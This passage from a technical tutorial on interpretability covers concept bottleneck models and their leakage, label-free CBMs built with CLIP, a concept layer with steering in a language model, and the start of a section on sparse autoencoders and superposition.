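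$$\hat g = \arg\min_g \sum_i L_C\bigl(g(x_i), c_i\bigr), \qquad \hat f = \arg\min_f \sum_i L_Y\bigl(f(c_i), y_i\bigr)$$

Sequential training fits $g$ in the same way, then fits $f$ to the scores that $g$ actually produces:

$$\hat f = \arg\min_f \sum_i L_Y\bigl(f(\hat g(x_i)), y_i\bigr)$$

Joint training fits both stages at once:

$$\hat f, \hat g = \arg\min_{f,g} \sum_i \Bigl[L_Y\bigl(f(g(x_i)), y_i\bigr) + \lambda L_C\bigl(g(x_i), c_i\bigr)\Bigr]$$

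$\lambda$ sets how heavily training penalises errors in the concept scores. As $\lambda$ approaches zero, the model becomes an ordinary network with a narrow layer. Only joint training lets errors in the final answer change how the model scores concepts. This can improve accuracy, but the scores may no longer measure the concepts they are labelled with.

### Birds and knees

Koh and colleagues tested the schemes on two tasks. In one, the model grades arthritis in knee X-rays from 0 to 3, using ten features that radiologists had rated, such as bone spurs and narrowing of the joint space. In the other, it identifies a bird as one of 200 species, using 112 yes-or-no attributes such as wing colour. Root mean square error (RMSE) measures the typical size of the grading error.

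| Model | Knee grade, RMSE | Bird species, error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.435 | 24.0% |
| Sequential | 0.418 | 24.3% |
| Joint | 0.418 | 19.9% |
| Ordinary network | 0.441 | 17.5% |

The bottleneck did not reduce accuracy on the knee task, but it reduced accuracy on the bird task by between 2 and 7 percentage points. The bird models got about 3% of attributes wrong, whereas linear probes on the ordinary network got 9% wrong, so training on the concepts made them considerably easier to read from the network. But the bird labels were more uniform than real ones. If most crows in the data had black wings, the researchers marked every crow as having black wings, including crows whose wings weren't visible.

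*Concept Bottleneck Models* also reports a version of the cow-on-grass test. Each species was pasted onto its own kind of background for training, and the backgrounds were shuffled for testing. The ordinary network misnamed 62.7% of the birds and the joint CBM 48.2%. Several species share each attribute, so in training an attribute appears against several backgrounds and is less strongly correlated with any one of them. The bottleneck clearly reduced the dependence on background, but the joint CBM's high error rate suggests that much of it remained.

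### Correcting a concept by hand

Because the answer depends on the input only through the concept scores, a person can overwrite a wrong score and recompute the answer. Suppose a toy model decides whether a bird belongs to one species from two concepts, "striped breast" and "yellow bill". It holds each score as a logit, a number $\ell$ that the function $\sigma(\ell) = 1/(1+e^{-\ell})$ converts to a probability. The answer stage computes

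$$s = 0.8\,\ell_{\text{striped}} + 0.5\,\ell_{\text{yellow}} - 0.5$$

In one photograph, a birder can see stripes, but the model computes $\ell_{\text{striped}} = -1$ (a probability of 0.27) and $\ell_{\text{yellow}} = 2$ (a probability of 0.88). Then $s = -0.8 + 1 - 0.5 = -0.3$, and the probability of the species is $\sigma(-0.3) = 0.43$, so the model predicts that the bird is not of this species.

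No finite logit corresponds to a probability of exactly 1, so Koh and colleagues set the logit of a present concept to the 95th percentile of its training values, and the logit of an absent concept to the 5th. If the 95th percentile here is 3, the new score is $s = 2.4 + 1 - 0.5 = 2.9$. The species probability rises to 0.95 and the answer changes to yes. It is easy to set the logit to 1 by mistake, which corresponds to a concept probability of 0.73 and gives a species probability of only 0.79.

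In the knee experiment, correcting two concepts per X-ray cut the RMSE from over 0.4 to about 0.3. Accuracy on birds also improved substantially, but only after corrections to several groups of attributes. Independent models gained the most, presumably because their answer stage had trained on true concept values. A joint knee model with a low $\lambda$ of 0.01 got slightly worse when the researchers replaced its concept scores with the true values.

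These corrections came from the dataset's own labels, so the simulated expert never made a mistake. *Measuring What Matters* (Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues, 2026) also simulated an expert who does make mistakes, using pictures of cartoon robots that a model must sort into two types by their body parts. The researchers wrote the rule that links parts to types, so they know which concepts matter. With a complete concept list, their CBM classified 84.5% of robots correctly before any corrections and 92.0% after perfect corrections, while an ordinary network reached 88%. A fallible expert can apparently help more by making fewer corrections. An expert who was right about each concept 80% of the time raised the CBM's accuracy to 88.6% by correcting at most one concept per robot, but only to 86.0% by answering for all of them.

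### Vectors instead of scores

A strict bottleneck loses accuracy when the list leaves out something that matters. Concept embedding models (CEMs) are the best-known response. Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues (2022), in *Concept Embedding Models*, replace each score with a vector. For every concept, the network computes one vector $c^+$ for "present", another vector $c^-$ for "absent", and a probability $\hat p$ that the concept is present. It passes on the mixture

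$$\hat c = \hat p\,c^+ + (1-\hat p)\,c^-$$

If $c^+ = (2, 1)$, $c^- = (0, -1)$ and $\hat p = 0.1$, the answer stage receives $(0.2, -0.8)$. If a person sees that the concept is present and sets $\hat p$ to 1, the answer stage receives $(2, 1)$ instead. During training, the procedure makes such corrections at random so that the answer stage learns to respond to them.

The network computes both vectors from the image, so two bird images can have the same probability for every concept and still produce different vectors for the answer stage. This is how CEMs recover accuracy, but the displayed concepts no longer determine the answer. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues presented the design as a way to avoid the trade-off between accuracy and explanation. In *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025) argue that CEMs are still subject to the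 trade-off and favour accuracy.

The robot benchmark supports Parisini's reading. With a complete concept list, the CEM matched the plain CBM at 84.2% before correction, but perfect corrections raised it only to 89.2%. Skirzyński and colleagues then trained both models on an incomplete list, which named only the six foot shapes in the training pictures, and tested them on ten shapes. The CEM led by 85.8% to 77.6% before correction, but by only two points once every concept was right. No architecture beat the ordinary network on the incomplete list, because people can only correct concepts that are on the list.

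### How a score can carry more than its concept

Leakage is information about the answer that passes through concept scores beyond what the concepts themselves mean. It doesn't require vectors. Parisini and colleagues demonstrate it with the rule $y = c_1 \text{ OR } c_2$, so the answer is 1 if either concept is present. Suppose joint training produces these scores for the first concept:

| $c_1$ | $c_2$ | $y$ | Score for $c_1$ |
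|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.4 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.9 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.9 |

Every score is correct when rounded to 0 or 1, so measuring concept accuracy reveals no problem. But an answer stage that uses only this score and outputs 1 whenever it exceeds 0.25 is also right every time, because the difference between 0.1 and 0.4 encodes the second concept. If a person replaces the 0.4 with its true value of 0, the answer changes from right to wrong.

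Mutual information, written $I(A;B)$, puts a number on this. It is the amount, in bits, by which knowing $A$ reduces uncertainty about $B$. Concept-task leakage is the extra information that a score $\hat C_i$ carries about the answer compared with the true concept $C_i$, and interconcept leakage is the extra information that two scores carry about each other:

$$I(\hat C_i; Y) - I(C_i; Y), \qquad I(\hat C_i; \hat C_j) - I(C_i; C_j)$$

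If the four rows are equally likely, the true first concept carries 0.31 bits about the answer and its score carries 0.81, so the concept-task leakage is the difference, 0.5 bits. If the second score is exact, the two scores share 0.5 bits, all of which is interconcept leakage because the true concepts carry no information about each other. The measures average these differences over concepts or pairs of concepts. For real scores, researchers have to estimate the mutual information, which is hard when the scores are long vectors.

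In Parisini's experiment with the OR rule, a joint model with $\lambda = 0.01$ produced scores for the first concept that resembled the answer more than the concept. This leakage can't occur in an independently trained model that rounds its scores before passing them on. Besides weak concept supervision, the main causes of leakage were overly expressive representations, incomplete concept lists and an answer stage too simple for the true rule. Parisini's clinical example is a model that recommends cancer treatment from local biopsies. The treatment depends on whether the cancer has spread, which no biopsy concept covers, so the score for "tumour grade" may come to include information about spread. A doctor who then corrects the grade also changes the model's hidden estimate of spread.

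Concept scores can also mislead for reasons other than leakage. *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models* (Sinha and Zhang, 2025) describes experiments in which CBMs still predicted that a concept was present after researchers had masked the part of the image that contained it.

### Leakage in four architectures

Skirzyński and colleagues measured leakage in four designs trained on the incomplete robot list. These were the plain CBM, the CEM, a probabilistic CBM, which represents each concept as a probability distribution over vectors, and an energy-based CBM, which trains concept detection and answer prediction together. The leakage figures come from one training run and the accuracies from ten.

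| Model | Concept-task leakage | Interconcept leakage | Accuracy uncorrected | Accuracy with all concepts corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain CBM | 0.0523 | 0.0124 | 77.6% | 85.7% |
| CEM | 0.0982 | 0.0240 | 85.8% | 87.6% |
| Probabilistic CBM | 0.1084 | 0.0414 | 86.1% | 86.1% |
| Energy-based CBM | 0.0017 | 0.0000 | 74.0% | 84.3% |

The energy-based model looks almost leak-free only because, until someone makes a correction, it predicts the answer directly from the image without using its concept scores. The scores therefore don't need to carry extra information, but they also don't explain the answer.

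The plain CBM's figure is misleading in the other direction, because its answer stage was trained on true concept labels and so could not learn to use any extra information in the scores. The metric measures what information the scores contain, and as with linear probes, a model may not use it.

A second test checked how each model uses its concepts by "correcting" it with its own answers, rounding a probability of 0.4 to "absent" and 0.6 to "present". Rounding doesn't change which concepts the model predicts are present, so a model that relies only on those predictions should give the same answers. The plain CBM lost no accuracy, but among the robots selected for correction, the CEM lost 18.0 percentage points and the probabilistic CBM 17.7. When given the true concept values instead, the CEM gained 9.3 points and the plain CBM 27.7. The CEM was therefore about 27 points more accurate with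 the true values than with its own rounded ones, but it gained only 9.3 overall because the replacement itself lowered its accuracy by 18.

This test takes little compute and needs no estimate of mutual information, so it is a good first check in a notebook. However, it counts some losses as leakage when they are not, because rounding 0.55 up to 1 also discards legitimate uncertainty about whether the concept is present.

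### The case for leakage

*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) disputes the view, held by most researchers in the field by 2026, that leakage is a defect to remove. Real concept lists are nearly always incomplete, and a model that predicts only from an incomplete list can't be accurate. For example, a strict bottleneck will struggle to recognise reptiles if "scales" is missing from the list. The missing information still has to reach the prediction, so the paper argues for controlling where it goes.

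The position paper calls leakage benign when it meets two conditions. They are easiest to state for a hybrid CBM, which places a set of unlabelled activations $Z$ beside the concept scores:

$$I(Y; Z \mid C) \approx I(Y; X \mid C), \qquad I(Y; \hat C_i \mid Z, \hat C_{-i}) \approx I(Y; C_i \mid C_{-i})$$

The condition on the left, sufficiency, requires the unlabelled activations to hold all the information in the input $X$ that helps predict the answer but is missing from the concepts. The condition on the right, localisation, requires each concept's own contribution to stay in its score, where a person can change it. The subscript $-i$ means all the concepts except the $i$th. To encourage both conditions, Espinosa Zarlenga adds a loss, $\mathcal L_{\text{int}}$, that measures errors in the answer when every concept is set to its true value.

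The main experiment used bird photographs and only 22 concepts. A hybrid model with 500 unlabelled activations, trained with this loss, named 73.3% of birds correctly, against 47.6% for an independent CBM. Both predicted the concepts about equally well, and correcting the concepts still improved the hybrid's answers. On average, 4.3 of the five largest weights for a species in the hybrid's answer stage belonged to concepts that were also in the independent model's top five. The overlap was 4.5 between two independent models trained from different random starts, and 2.0 between the independent model and a hybrid trained without the extra loss.

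These results refute the claim that leakage always makes corrections useless, but they are less convincing on whether the hybrid explains its predictions. Its 26-point lead comes from unnamed activations, and 500 small weights can add up to a large effect even when the five largest all belong to named concepts. Espinosa Zarlenga replies that a strict model with an incomplete list can't fully explain its predictions either. But a strict CBM's concept scores fully account for its own answer, even though they may account badly for the bird's actual species. The hybrid probably suits someone who wants accurate predictions and a partial explanation, but an auditor who has to know why the model gave a particular answer has good reason to refuse it.

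### When a partial correction does harm

People rarely check every concept, and a model that predicts well after all 50 concepts are corrected may still predict badly after only three are. Suppose a severity score is the sum of two concept ratings whose true values are 1 and 2. If a model predicts 2 and 1, the errors cancel and the total of 3 is right. Correcting only the first rating lowers the total to 2, and correcting both restores it to 3.

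Leakage can cause the same problem in another way. The unlabelled activations may compensate for a typical mistake in a concept score, and they stay the same when a person corrects the score. In October 2026, Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues proved in *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-Based Models* that the two conditions for benign leakage don't rule out harm. They constructed cases in which localisation holds exactly and sufficiency holds as closely as one likes, yet correcting the concepts raises the expected squared error by any chosen amount. The harm can be unlimited partly because squared error has no upper bound, but any harm is enough to break the guarantee. Espinosa Zarlenga is a co-author, so the paper is better read as a revision of the earlier position than as an attack on it.

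To measure how common the problem is, they trained hybrid models for 80 different sets of 50 bird concepts and applied corrections in 512 random orders. Without special training, correcting every concept raised the average loss by 0.0198. With $\mathcal L_{\text{int}}$ added to training, it lowered the average loss slightly. Even so, in 91.2% of the orders the average loss rose above its starting level at some point.

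Their remedy penalises each correction that makes matters worse. If $\ell_S$ is the loss for an example after correcting the concepts in the set $S$, the new term is

$$\mathcal L_{\text{mono}} = \mathbb E\bigl[\max(0,\ \ell_{S \cup \{i\}} - \ell_S)\bigr]$$

averaged over examples, random sets $S$ and random next corrections $i$. Adding it to $\mathcal L_{\text{int}}$ cut the share of harmful orders to 51.4% and left species accuracy at about 78%. The 91.2% sounds worse than it is, because a single tiny rise among 50 steps is enough to mark an order as harmful. The largest rise along the way averaged only 0.0054 before the remedy and 0.0004 after it. A user who corrects three concepts should still not assume that each one helped. More of the harm appeared when the concept list left out more of what determines the species.

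### Do these models help people decide?

All of these experiments simulate the person. Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026) tested real people in two online studies, reported in *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* In one study, a final sample of 363 people judged whether emails were legitimate or fraudulent, using somewhat subjective concepts such as "time pressure". In the other, a final sample of 342 people told two species of sparrow apart using visible features such as a striped chest. Each person classified ten items, and the model was right about eight of them. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of four levels of support.

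| Support | Accuracy on emails | Accuracy on sparrows |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 73% |
| Model's answer only | 81% | 79% |
| Answer and six concepts | 83% | 82% |
| Answer and six concepts that the user can change | 83% | 83% |

On emails, all three kinds of AI support beat no support, with no significant difference among them overall. But when the model was wrong, people who saw the concepts decided correctly 68% of the time, compared with 55% for those who saw only the answer. On sparrows, only the two concept conditions were significantly better than no support, but neither was significantly better than the answer alone.

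With sparrows, participants used the controls to change 33% of the wrongly detected concepts and 5% of the correct ones. They were right in 88% of the trials where they made changes and 79% of those where they didn't. With emails, making changes did not improve accuracy.

Bogani and colleagues conclude that interactive concepts can improve on the model's answer alone if the task feels difficult, the concepts are easy to see and people use the controls. The support for this is thin. About a third of the people who could change concepts never did. Excluding them raises accuracy on sparrows to 86%, which is significantly better than with the answer alone (p = 0.049). But people who choose to use the controls may be more careful, and excluding the others undoes the random assignment. The researchers acknowledge this possibility and point out that the same exclusion made no difference on emails,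 which is only slightly reassuring.

Active users were also less inclined to agree that the system could outperform a novice, perhaps because they had seen its mistakes. The model was wrong about one item in five, so their doubt may have been reasonable. Both studies used six concepts and two classes, whereas Koh's bird model has 200 species and 112 concepts, far more than most people would check for each photograph.

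## Concept bottlenecks built without hand labels

Koh's bird classifier needed labels for 112 attributes as well as species names, and few datasets include attribute labels like these. A label-free concept bottleneck model uses two existing models instead of hand-labeled concepts. A language model proposes the concepts, and CLIP, an image-and-text model, estimates how well each concept fits each image.

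### Comparing an image with a phrase

In *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) trained CLIP on 400 million image-text pairs from the internet. One network turns an image into a vector, and another turns text into a vector of the same length. For a batch of $N$ pairs, training raises the cosine similarity of the $N$ true pairs and lowers that of the $N^2 - N$ mismatched ones. Each batch had 32,768 true pairs, which gives about a billion mismatched ones.

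After training, CLIP can compare any image with any phrase. If an image has the vector (0.6, 0.8) and "a red head" has the vector (0.8, 0.6), their similarity is $0.48 + 0.48 = 0.96$. If "a steering wheel" has the vector (0.8, −0.6), its similarity to the image is 0. CLIP can classify a photograph by choosing the class name most similar to it. On ImageNet, a standard set of 1,000 classes, this method matched the accuracy of the original ResNet-50 without using any of the 1.28 million labelled images that ResNet-50 was trained on.

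### From class names to a classifier

Oikarinen, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models*, start with an ordinary image network, whose weights they leave unchanged, and add two layers:

1. Ask the language model GPT-3 for the most important features of each class, the things commonly seen around it, and its broader categories. For "goldfish", the features included "bright orange color" and "a small mouth".
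2. Remove poor concepts with a series of filters.
3. Train a linear projection that turns the network's features into one score per concept, using CLIP similarities in place of labels.
4. Train a linear layer that predicts the class from the concept scores, with a penalty that sets most of its weights to zero.

For CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, GPT-3 produced 177 concepts. The filters removed three that were longer than 30 characters, ten that were too close to a class name, such as "a car" for "automobile", and ten near-duplicates. They also removed seven that had no good match in the training images according to CLIP, and five whose CLIP similarities the projection could not reproduce, which left 142. The filters hardly affect accuracy, which was 86.3% with them and 86.6% without, but they make the explanations more useful. Without them, the three largest weights for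 "automobile" belonged to "cars", "car" and "a car".

In step 3, the concept scores for an image $x$ are $W_c f(x)$, where $f(x)$ holds the network's features and $W_c$ is the projection to be learned. For concept $j$, let $p_j$ list its CLIP similarity to every training image, and let $q_j$ list its scores for the same images. Training shifts and rescales both lists to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, written $\bar p_j$ and $\bar q_j$, then cubes every entry and minimises

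$$L(W_c) = -\sum_j \frac{\bar q_j^{\,3} \cdot \bar p_j^{\,3}}{\lVert \bar q_j^{\,3}\rVert\,\lVert \bar p_j^{\,3}\rVert}$$

Each term is a cosine similarity, so a perfect match contributes −1. Cubing turns a value of 3 into 27 and a value of 0.5 into 0.125, which gives most of the influence to the images that fit the concept best. The last filter removes any concept whose similarity is below 0.45 on validation images.

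The final layer keeps 25 to 35 nonzero weights per class. The table compares the concept bottleneck model's accuracy with that of the original network and a version of that network with a sparse final layer but no concepts.

| Dataset | Concepts | Original network | Sparse, no concepts | Label-free CBM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 128 | 88.8% | 83.0% | 86.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | 824 | 70.1% | 58.3% | 65.1% |
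| Birds, 200 species | 211 | 76.7% | 76.0% | 74.3% |
| Places365 (scenes) | 2,202 | 48.6% | 38.5% | 43.7% |
| ImageNet | 4,505 | 76.1% | 74.4% | 72.0% |

A concept's contribution to a class is its standardised score times its weight. For a photograph of a red-headed woodpecker, the largest contribution came from "a red head". "A rosy breast" also supported the right answer, because its weight was negative and its score was below average. A user can change the scores as in any CBM. The ImageNet model mistook a strainer for a poke bonnet, a type of hat. Lowering the score for "a hat" from 2.70 to 0 corrected the answer.

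Paid online raters agreed 76.4% of the time that a concept's name fit its ten highest-scoring images. For neurons in the original network, which another CLIP-based method had named, they agreed 65.2% of the time. This is reasonable evidence that the scores match the concepts' names, at least for the highest-scoring images. But when Oikarinen and colleagues generated a new set of concepts for ImageNet, the explanations of individual images changed considerably, although accuracy stayed at about 72%. They also advise using real concept labels, where they exist, in fields such as medicine where CLIP may be weak.

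### Do the named concepts do the work?

Both added layers are linear, so the class scores are $W_F W_c f(x)$, where $W_F$ holds the final layer's weights, and the product $W_F W_c$ is a single matrix. Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models*, call this the linearity problem. Suppose the network has two features, $a$ and $b$, and the class depends only on $a$. If the concept scores are $c_1 = a + b$ and $c_2 = a - b$, the final layer can recover $a$ as $\tfrac12 c_1 + \tfrac12 c_2$, whatever names the two scores have. Tapli and colleagues trained linear CBMs on ImageNet100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet, and got over 85% accuracy both with random strings as concepts and with terms from Roman law.

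The algebra alone isn't conclusive for the label-free model, because a final layer with about 30 weights per class can't undo every mixture of features. Park (2026) tested the model more directly in *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models*, published on 30 November. Park shuffled the concept labels among the training images, so a picture of a goldfish might get the labels of a lorry. Each set of labels still looked realistic but was no longer related to its image or class. A model that predicts through the meaning of its concepts should then do no better than chance, which is 1% on CIFAR-100.

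Park shuffled the CLIP similarities for the label-free model and retrained it. It reached 65.3%, about the same as the 64.8% it reached with unshuffled similarities. A hard CBM, which passes only zeros and ones to its final layer, fell to 1.0%. With shuffled labels, a hard CBM can at best predict each concept's overall frequency, which is the same for every image. The label-free model's scores still vary from image to image, and standardising them magnifies even faint variation, which the final layer can use.

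To run the test, Park had to switch off the 0.45 cut-off, which would have removed every concept. Since meaningless scores give the same accuracy, a label-free model's accuracy is no evidence that its concept names explain its predictions. The result doesn't mean that the names are wrong, because a normally trained label-free model has scores that follow CLIP's.

Corrections provide a second test. On CIFAR-10, Park revealed the true concept values in random order:

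| Model | No corrections | 10 concepts | 50 concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label-free CBM | 86.7% | 85.1% | 77.8% |
| Hard CBM | 86.8% | 87.4% | 89.3% |

The "true" values here are also CLIP's judgments, converted to yes or no. For the label-free model, Park replaced each score with the average score of training images that had the same yes-or-no label. Like the rounding test on the robots, this discards legitimate information, so leakage may not account for the whole decline. Still, correcting concepts, as in the strainer example, does not help on average.

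### Making the choice of concepts matter

Tapli and colleagues propose three changes. The first is to insert a ReLU between two linear layers in the concept projection. With this change, replacing sensible concepts with random strings lowered accuracy on ImageNet100 by about 25 percentage points, whereas the same replacement did not affect the linear model's accuracy.

This is an improvement, but the leak is still large. The nonlinear model scored 85.5% with sensible concepts, so it must have scored about 60% with random strings, where chance is 1%. This is probably because the second layer of the projection and the final classifier are both linear with nothing between them, so together they are still equivalent to a single matrix.

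The second proposal is to check a list of concepts before any training. For each image, the method takes the 100 concepts with the highest standardised similarities, converts their similarities into probabilities $p_j$ that sum to 1, and computes the entropy $H = -\sum_j p_j \log p_j$. Entropy is low when a few concepts stand out, and reaches its maximum of $\log 100 \approx 4.61$ when all 100 fit equally well.

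| Concept list | ImageNet100 | Birds | Places365 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant | 3.66 | 4.31 | 3.08 |
| Roman law | 4.50 | 4.49 | 4.51 |
| Random strings | 4.57 | 4.55 | 4.57 |

The measure clearly separates good lists from bad ones for everyday objects and scenes. For birds, attributes chosen by people scored only slightly better than terms from Roman law, perhaps because the image-and-text model behind the measure is poor at fine detail. The calculation needs no training, so it is a quick first check in a notebook.

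The third proposal tries to recover lost accuracy by training the final layer to imitate a linear probe on the original network's features. This raised accuracy from 82.3% to 85.5% on ImageNet100, where the probe itself reached 91.3%, and from 33.6% to 35.4% on Places365, where the probe reached 47.3%. But the probe uses no concepts, and imitating it rewards the CBM for passing on whatever information the probe uses. Tapli and colleagues acknowledge that these models still need testing for leakage. Park's shuffling test would suit this purpose.

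All these methods fix the concept list in advance. Discover-then-Name instead extracts directions from CLIP's image vectors and names them afterwards.

### A concept layer inside a language model

In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) built a concept layer into Steerling-8B and trained the layer together with the rest of the model. Steerling-8B is an eight-billion-parameter language model that generates text by filling in masked tokens, one block at a time.

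The labels again came from other models. A language model tagged 44 million short passages, which gave about 14 million distinct tags. The team grouped the tags into clusters, discarded the incoherent ones, had the language model name the rest, and merged near-duplicates, which left 33,732 concepts. They then trained a smaller model to assign these concepts to passages and used it to label 1.5 trillion tokens of text.

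In a blind comparison covering only 34 concepts, people rated how well names fit each concept's most characteristic words. Generated names averaged 3.98 out of 5, and names written by other people averaged 3.50. Assigning concepts to passages was less reliable. When a language model rated the relevance of labels on the same scale, labels on new passages averaged 2.94, compared with 3.50 for labels taken directly from the original tags.

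The concept layer sits just before the output. It splits the final hidden state $h$ of each token into three parts:

$$h = \hat k + \hat u + \varepsilon, \qquad \hat k = \sum_i k_i K_i, \qquad \hat u = \sum_j u_j U_j$$

Here $k_i$ is the strength of named concept $i$, between 0 and 1, and $K_i$ is a vector learned for that concept. The second sum does the same for a larger set of unnamed concepts, which the model learns without labels. The remainder $\varepsilon$ is whatever the two sums miss. The model scores each possible output token $y$ by taking the dot product of $h$ with a vector $W_y$, so the score splits in the same way:

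$$\ell_y = \hat k \cdot W_y + \hat u \cdot W_y + \varepsilon \cdot W_y$$

Madsen and colleagues stress that this split is exact, but it would be exact for any concept vectors, even random ones, because the remainder makes up the difference. Whether the split explains anything depends on what training puts into each of the three parts.

The labels apply to whole passages, so training combines a concept's strengths $k_t$ at a passage's masked tokens $t$ into the probability that the concept appears at least once, $1 - \prod_t (1 - k_t)$. For example, strengths of 0.5 and 0.4 at two tokens give $1 - 0.5 \times 0.6 = 0.7$. The concept loss compares this probability with the passage's label. A second loss trains the unnamed part to reproduce what the correct named concepts don't account for, and a third penalises correlation between the named and unnamed parts. Training also drops the unnamed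 part at random so that the model learns not to depend on it. To limit leakage, the correct labels replace the predicted strengths at every step early in training and less often later.

### What it costs and what it returns

The concept layer accounts for about 4% of Steerling-8B's parameters. On benchmarks, the model came within about 10% of the average of similar-sized open models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computation. That comparison doesn't show how much the concept layer itself lowers performance, because the models also differ in training data and design.

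Madsen and colleagues made a cleaner comparison with smaller models, training the same designs with and without the layer over a thousandfold range of computation. They conclude that the layer imposes a small penalty that stays fixed as scale increases. The smallest models are a poor guide, however, because the concept layer makes up about 89% of the parameters in a 10-million-parameter model. The researchers acknowledge that this handicap makes the larger models' improvement look faster than it is.

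Concept attribution gives a ranked list of concepts for a passage the model has written. If a concept has a strength of 0.5 at some token and $K_i \cdot W_y = 4$, it adds 2 to that token's score. Summing over the tokens gives the concept's contribution to the passage. On average, the concepts accounted for 87.6% of the total size of the three terms in the token score. That figure includes unnamed concepts, so the share a reader could understand from the list of names is smaller.

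A language model also rated how well each concept's name matched the tokens whose scores that concept raises most, giving an average of 3.77 out of 5. Training did not directly reward this match, so the result is fairly encouraging evidence that the names are meaningful.

To steer the model towards a concept, one scales $K_i$ to length one, giving $e$, and adds $\gamma e$ to the hidden states at the masked positions, from a chosen layer onward. The same $\gamma$ affects some concepts much more than others, so Madsen and colleagues set

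$$\gamma = \frac{\tau}{\max_y\, e \cdot W_y}$$

where $\tau$ is the same for all concepts. If $\tau = 6$ and the direction raises its most favoured token by 0.5 per unit, then $\gamma = 12$. This calibration covers only the direct effect on the output. The added vector also passes through the remaining nonlinear layers, so the exact split of the token scores doesn't predict the full result.

Subtracting a concept's direction to suppress it lowers the scores of related tokens but raises those of tokens whose vectors point the opposite way. When the researchers subtracted a concept for academic and commercial publishing, the scores of "problem" and "breakpoints" went up. Their method therefore combines a negative $\gamma$ with a second correction, which subtracts $s \cdot \mathrm{ReLU}(e \cdot W_y)$ from each token's score, where $s$ sets the strength. The ReLU limits this correction to tokens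 whose scores the concept raises.

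## Finding features with sparse autoencoders

Unlike Steerling-8B, which needed a list of named concepts before training, a sparse autoencoder (SAE) needs no list and works on a finished model. It is a small second network that learns a dictionary of thousands of directions and rewrites each of the model's activations as a sum of a few of them. These directions are called latents, and researchers hope they match the features the model uses.

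### Why single neurons are hard to interpret

The easiest place to look for features is in single neurons. Some have a clear meaning, such as the neurons that detect curves in the image classifier InceptionV1. Others are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to unrelated things. One neuron in InceptionV1, for example, responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. In language models, neurons with one clear meaning seem to be rare.

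The usual explanation is superposition. A layer with 100 neurons has room for only 100 directions at right angles to one another, so any further features have to share neurons. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, point out that the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of neurons, so a layer can represent many more features if some overlap is acceptable. The overlap causes interference, in which one active feature makes others appear slightly active too. Interference does little harm if features are sparse, meaning each is absent from most inputs, because few then interfere at once.

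To demonstrate this, they trained small ReLU networks to compress five features of unequal importance into two numbers and then recover them. When the features were usually present, the networks stored the two most important at right angles and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, the networks stored four, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, they stored all five, arranged as a pentagon.

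Superposition does occur in small networks, but whether it explains polysemantic neurons in large ones is less certain. Barez and colleagues note that neurons can become polysemantic even when a network has enough neurons to give each feature its own, and that methods like SAEs can find interpretable directions where there is no superposition.

### Three features in two dimensions

Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition*, use colours as an example. Suppose a layer with two neurons has to represent amounts of red, green and blue. It can give them three directions of length one, evenly spaced around a circle:

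$$\text{red} = (1, 0), \qquad \text{green} = \left(-\tfrac12, \tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right), \qquad \text{blue} = \left(-\tfrac12, -\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right)$$

The first neuron's value is 1 for pure red and −½ for both pure green and pure blue, so it responds to all three. To read a colour back, one takes the dot product of the activation with each direction and replaces negative results with zero.

| Colour | True amounts of red, green, blue | Activation | Amounts read back |
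|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 1, 0, 0 | (1, 0) | 1, 0, 0 |
| Yellow | 1, 1, 0 | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| White | 1, 1, 1 | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 |

The readout is exact when one feature is active. With two, it identifies the right pair but halves the amounts, and with three it fails completely. The activation can also be ambiguous. A dark red with amounts (⅓, 0, 0) and a salmon pink with amounts (1, ⅔, ⅔) both give the activation (⅓, 0). If at most two features can be active, only the dark red is possible.

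Ivanitskiy and colleagues prove more general limits for a readout of this kind with a suitable constant added. If a layer has $d$ neurons and $n$ well-spread feature directions, the readout can identify any set of up to roughly $\sqrt d$ active features, ignoring constant factors. For randomly chosen sets, it nearly always succeeds up to the order of $d/\log n$ features. These results assume that each feature is simply on or off and that the directions are known, whereas an SAE has to find the directions first.

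### Encoder, decoder and penalty

An SAE has two parts. The encoder turns an activation $h$ into a list of strengths $z$, one for each latent. The decoder multiplies each latent's direction, a column of the matrix $W_{\text{dec}}$, by its strength and adds up the results to give a reconstruction $\hat h$:

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}h + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat h = W_{\text{dec}}z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

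Training adjusts all four sets of numbers to minimise the reconstruction error plus a sparsity penalty:

$$\mathcal L = \lVert h - \hat h\rVert_2^2 + \lambda \sum_j z_j$$

Penalizing the number of nonzero strengths would be more direct, but that count stays the same when a strength changes slightly, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere and can't guide training. The sum of the strengths has a useful gradient but causes two problems. First, training could lower the penalty without changing the reconstruction by halving every strength and doubling the length of every direction, so most implementations fix the directions at length one. Second, the penalty makes the strengths too small, an effect called shrinkage. If one feature of strength 1 is present and $\lambda = 0.4$, the loss for a learned strength $z$ is $(1-z)^2 + 0.4z$, which is lowest at $z = 0.8$.

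Older dictionary learning methods search for the best strengths separately for each activation. An SAE's encoder estimates them in a single step, which is much faster but less accurate, as the halved amounts for yellow illustrate.

### Four common variants

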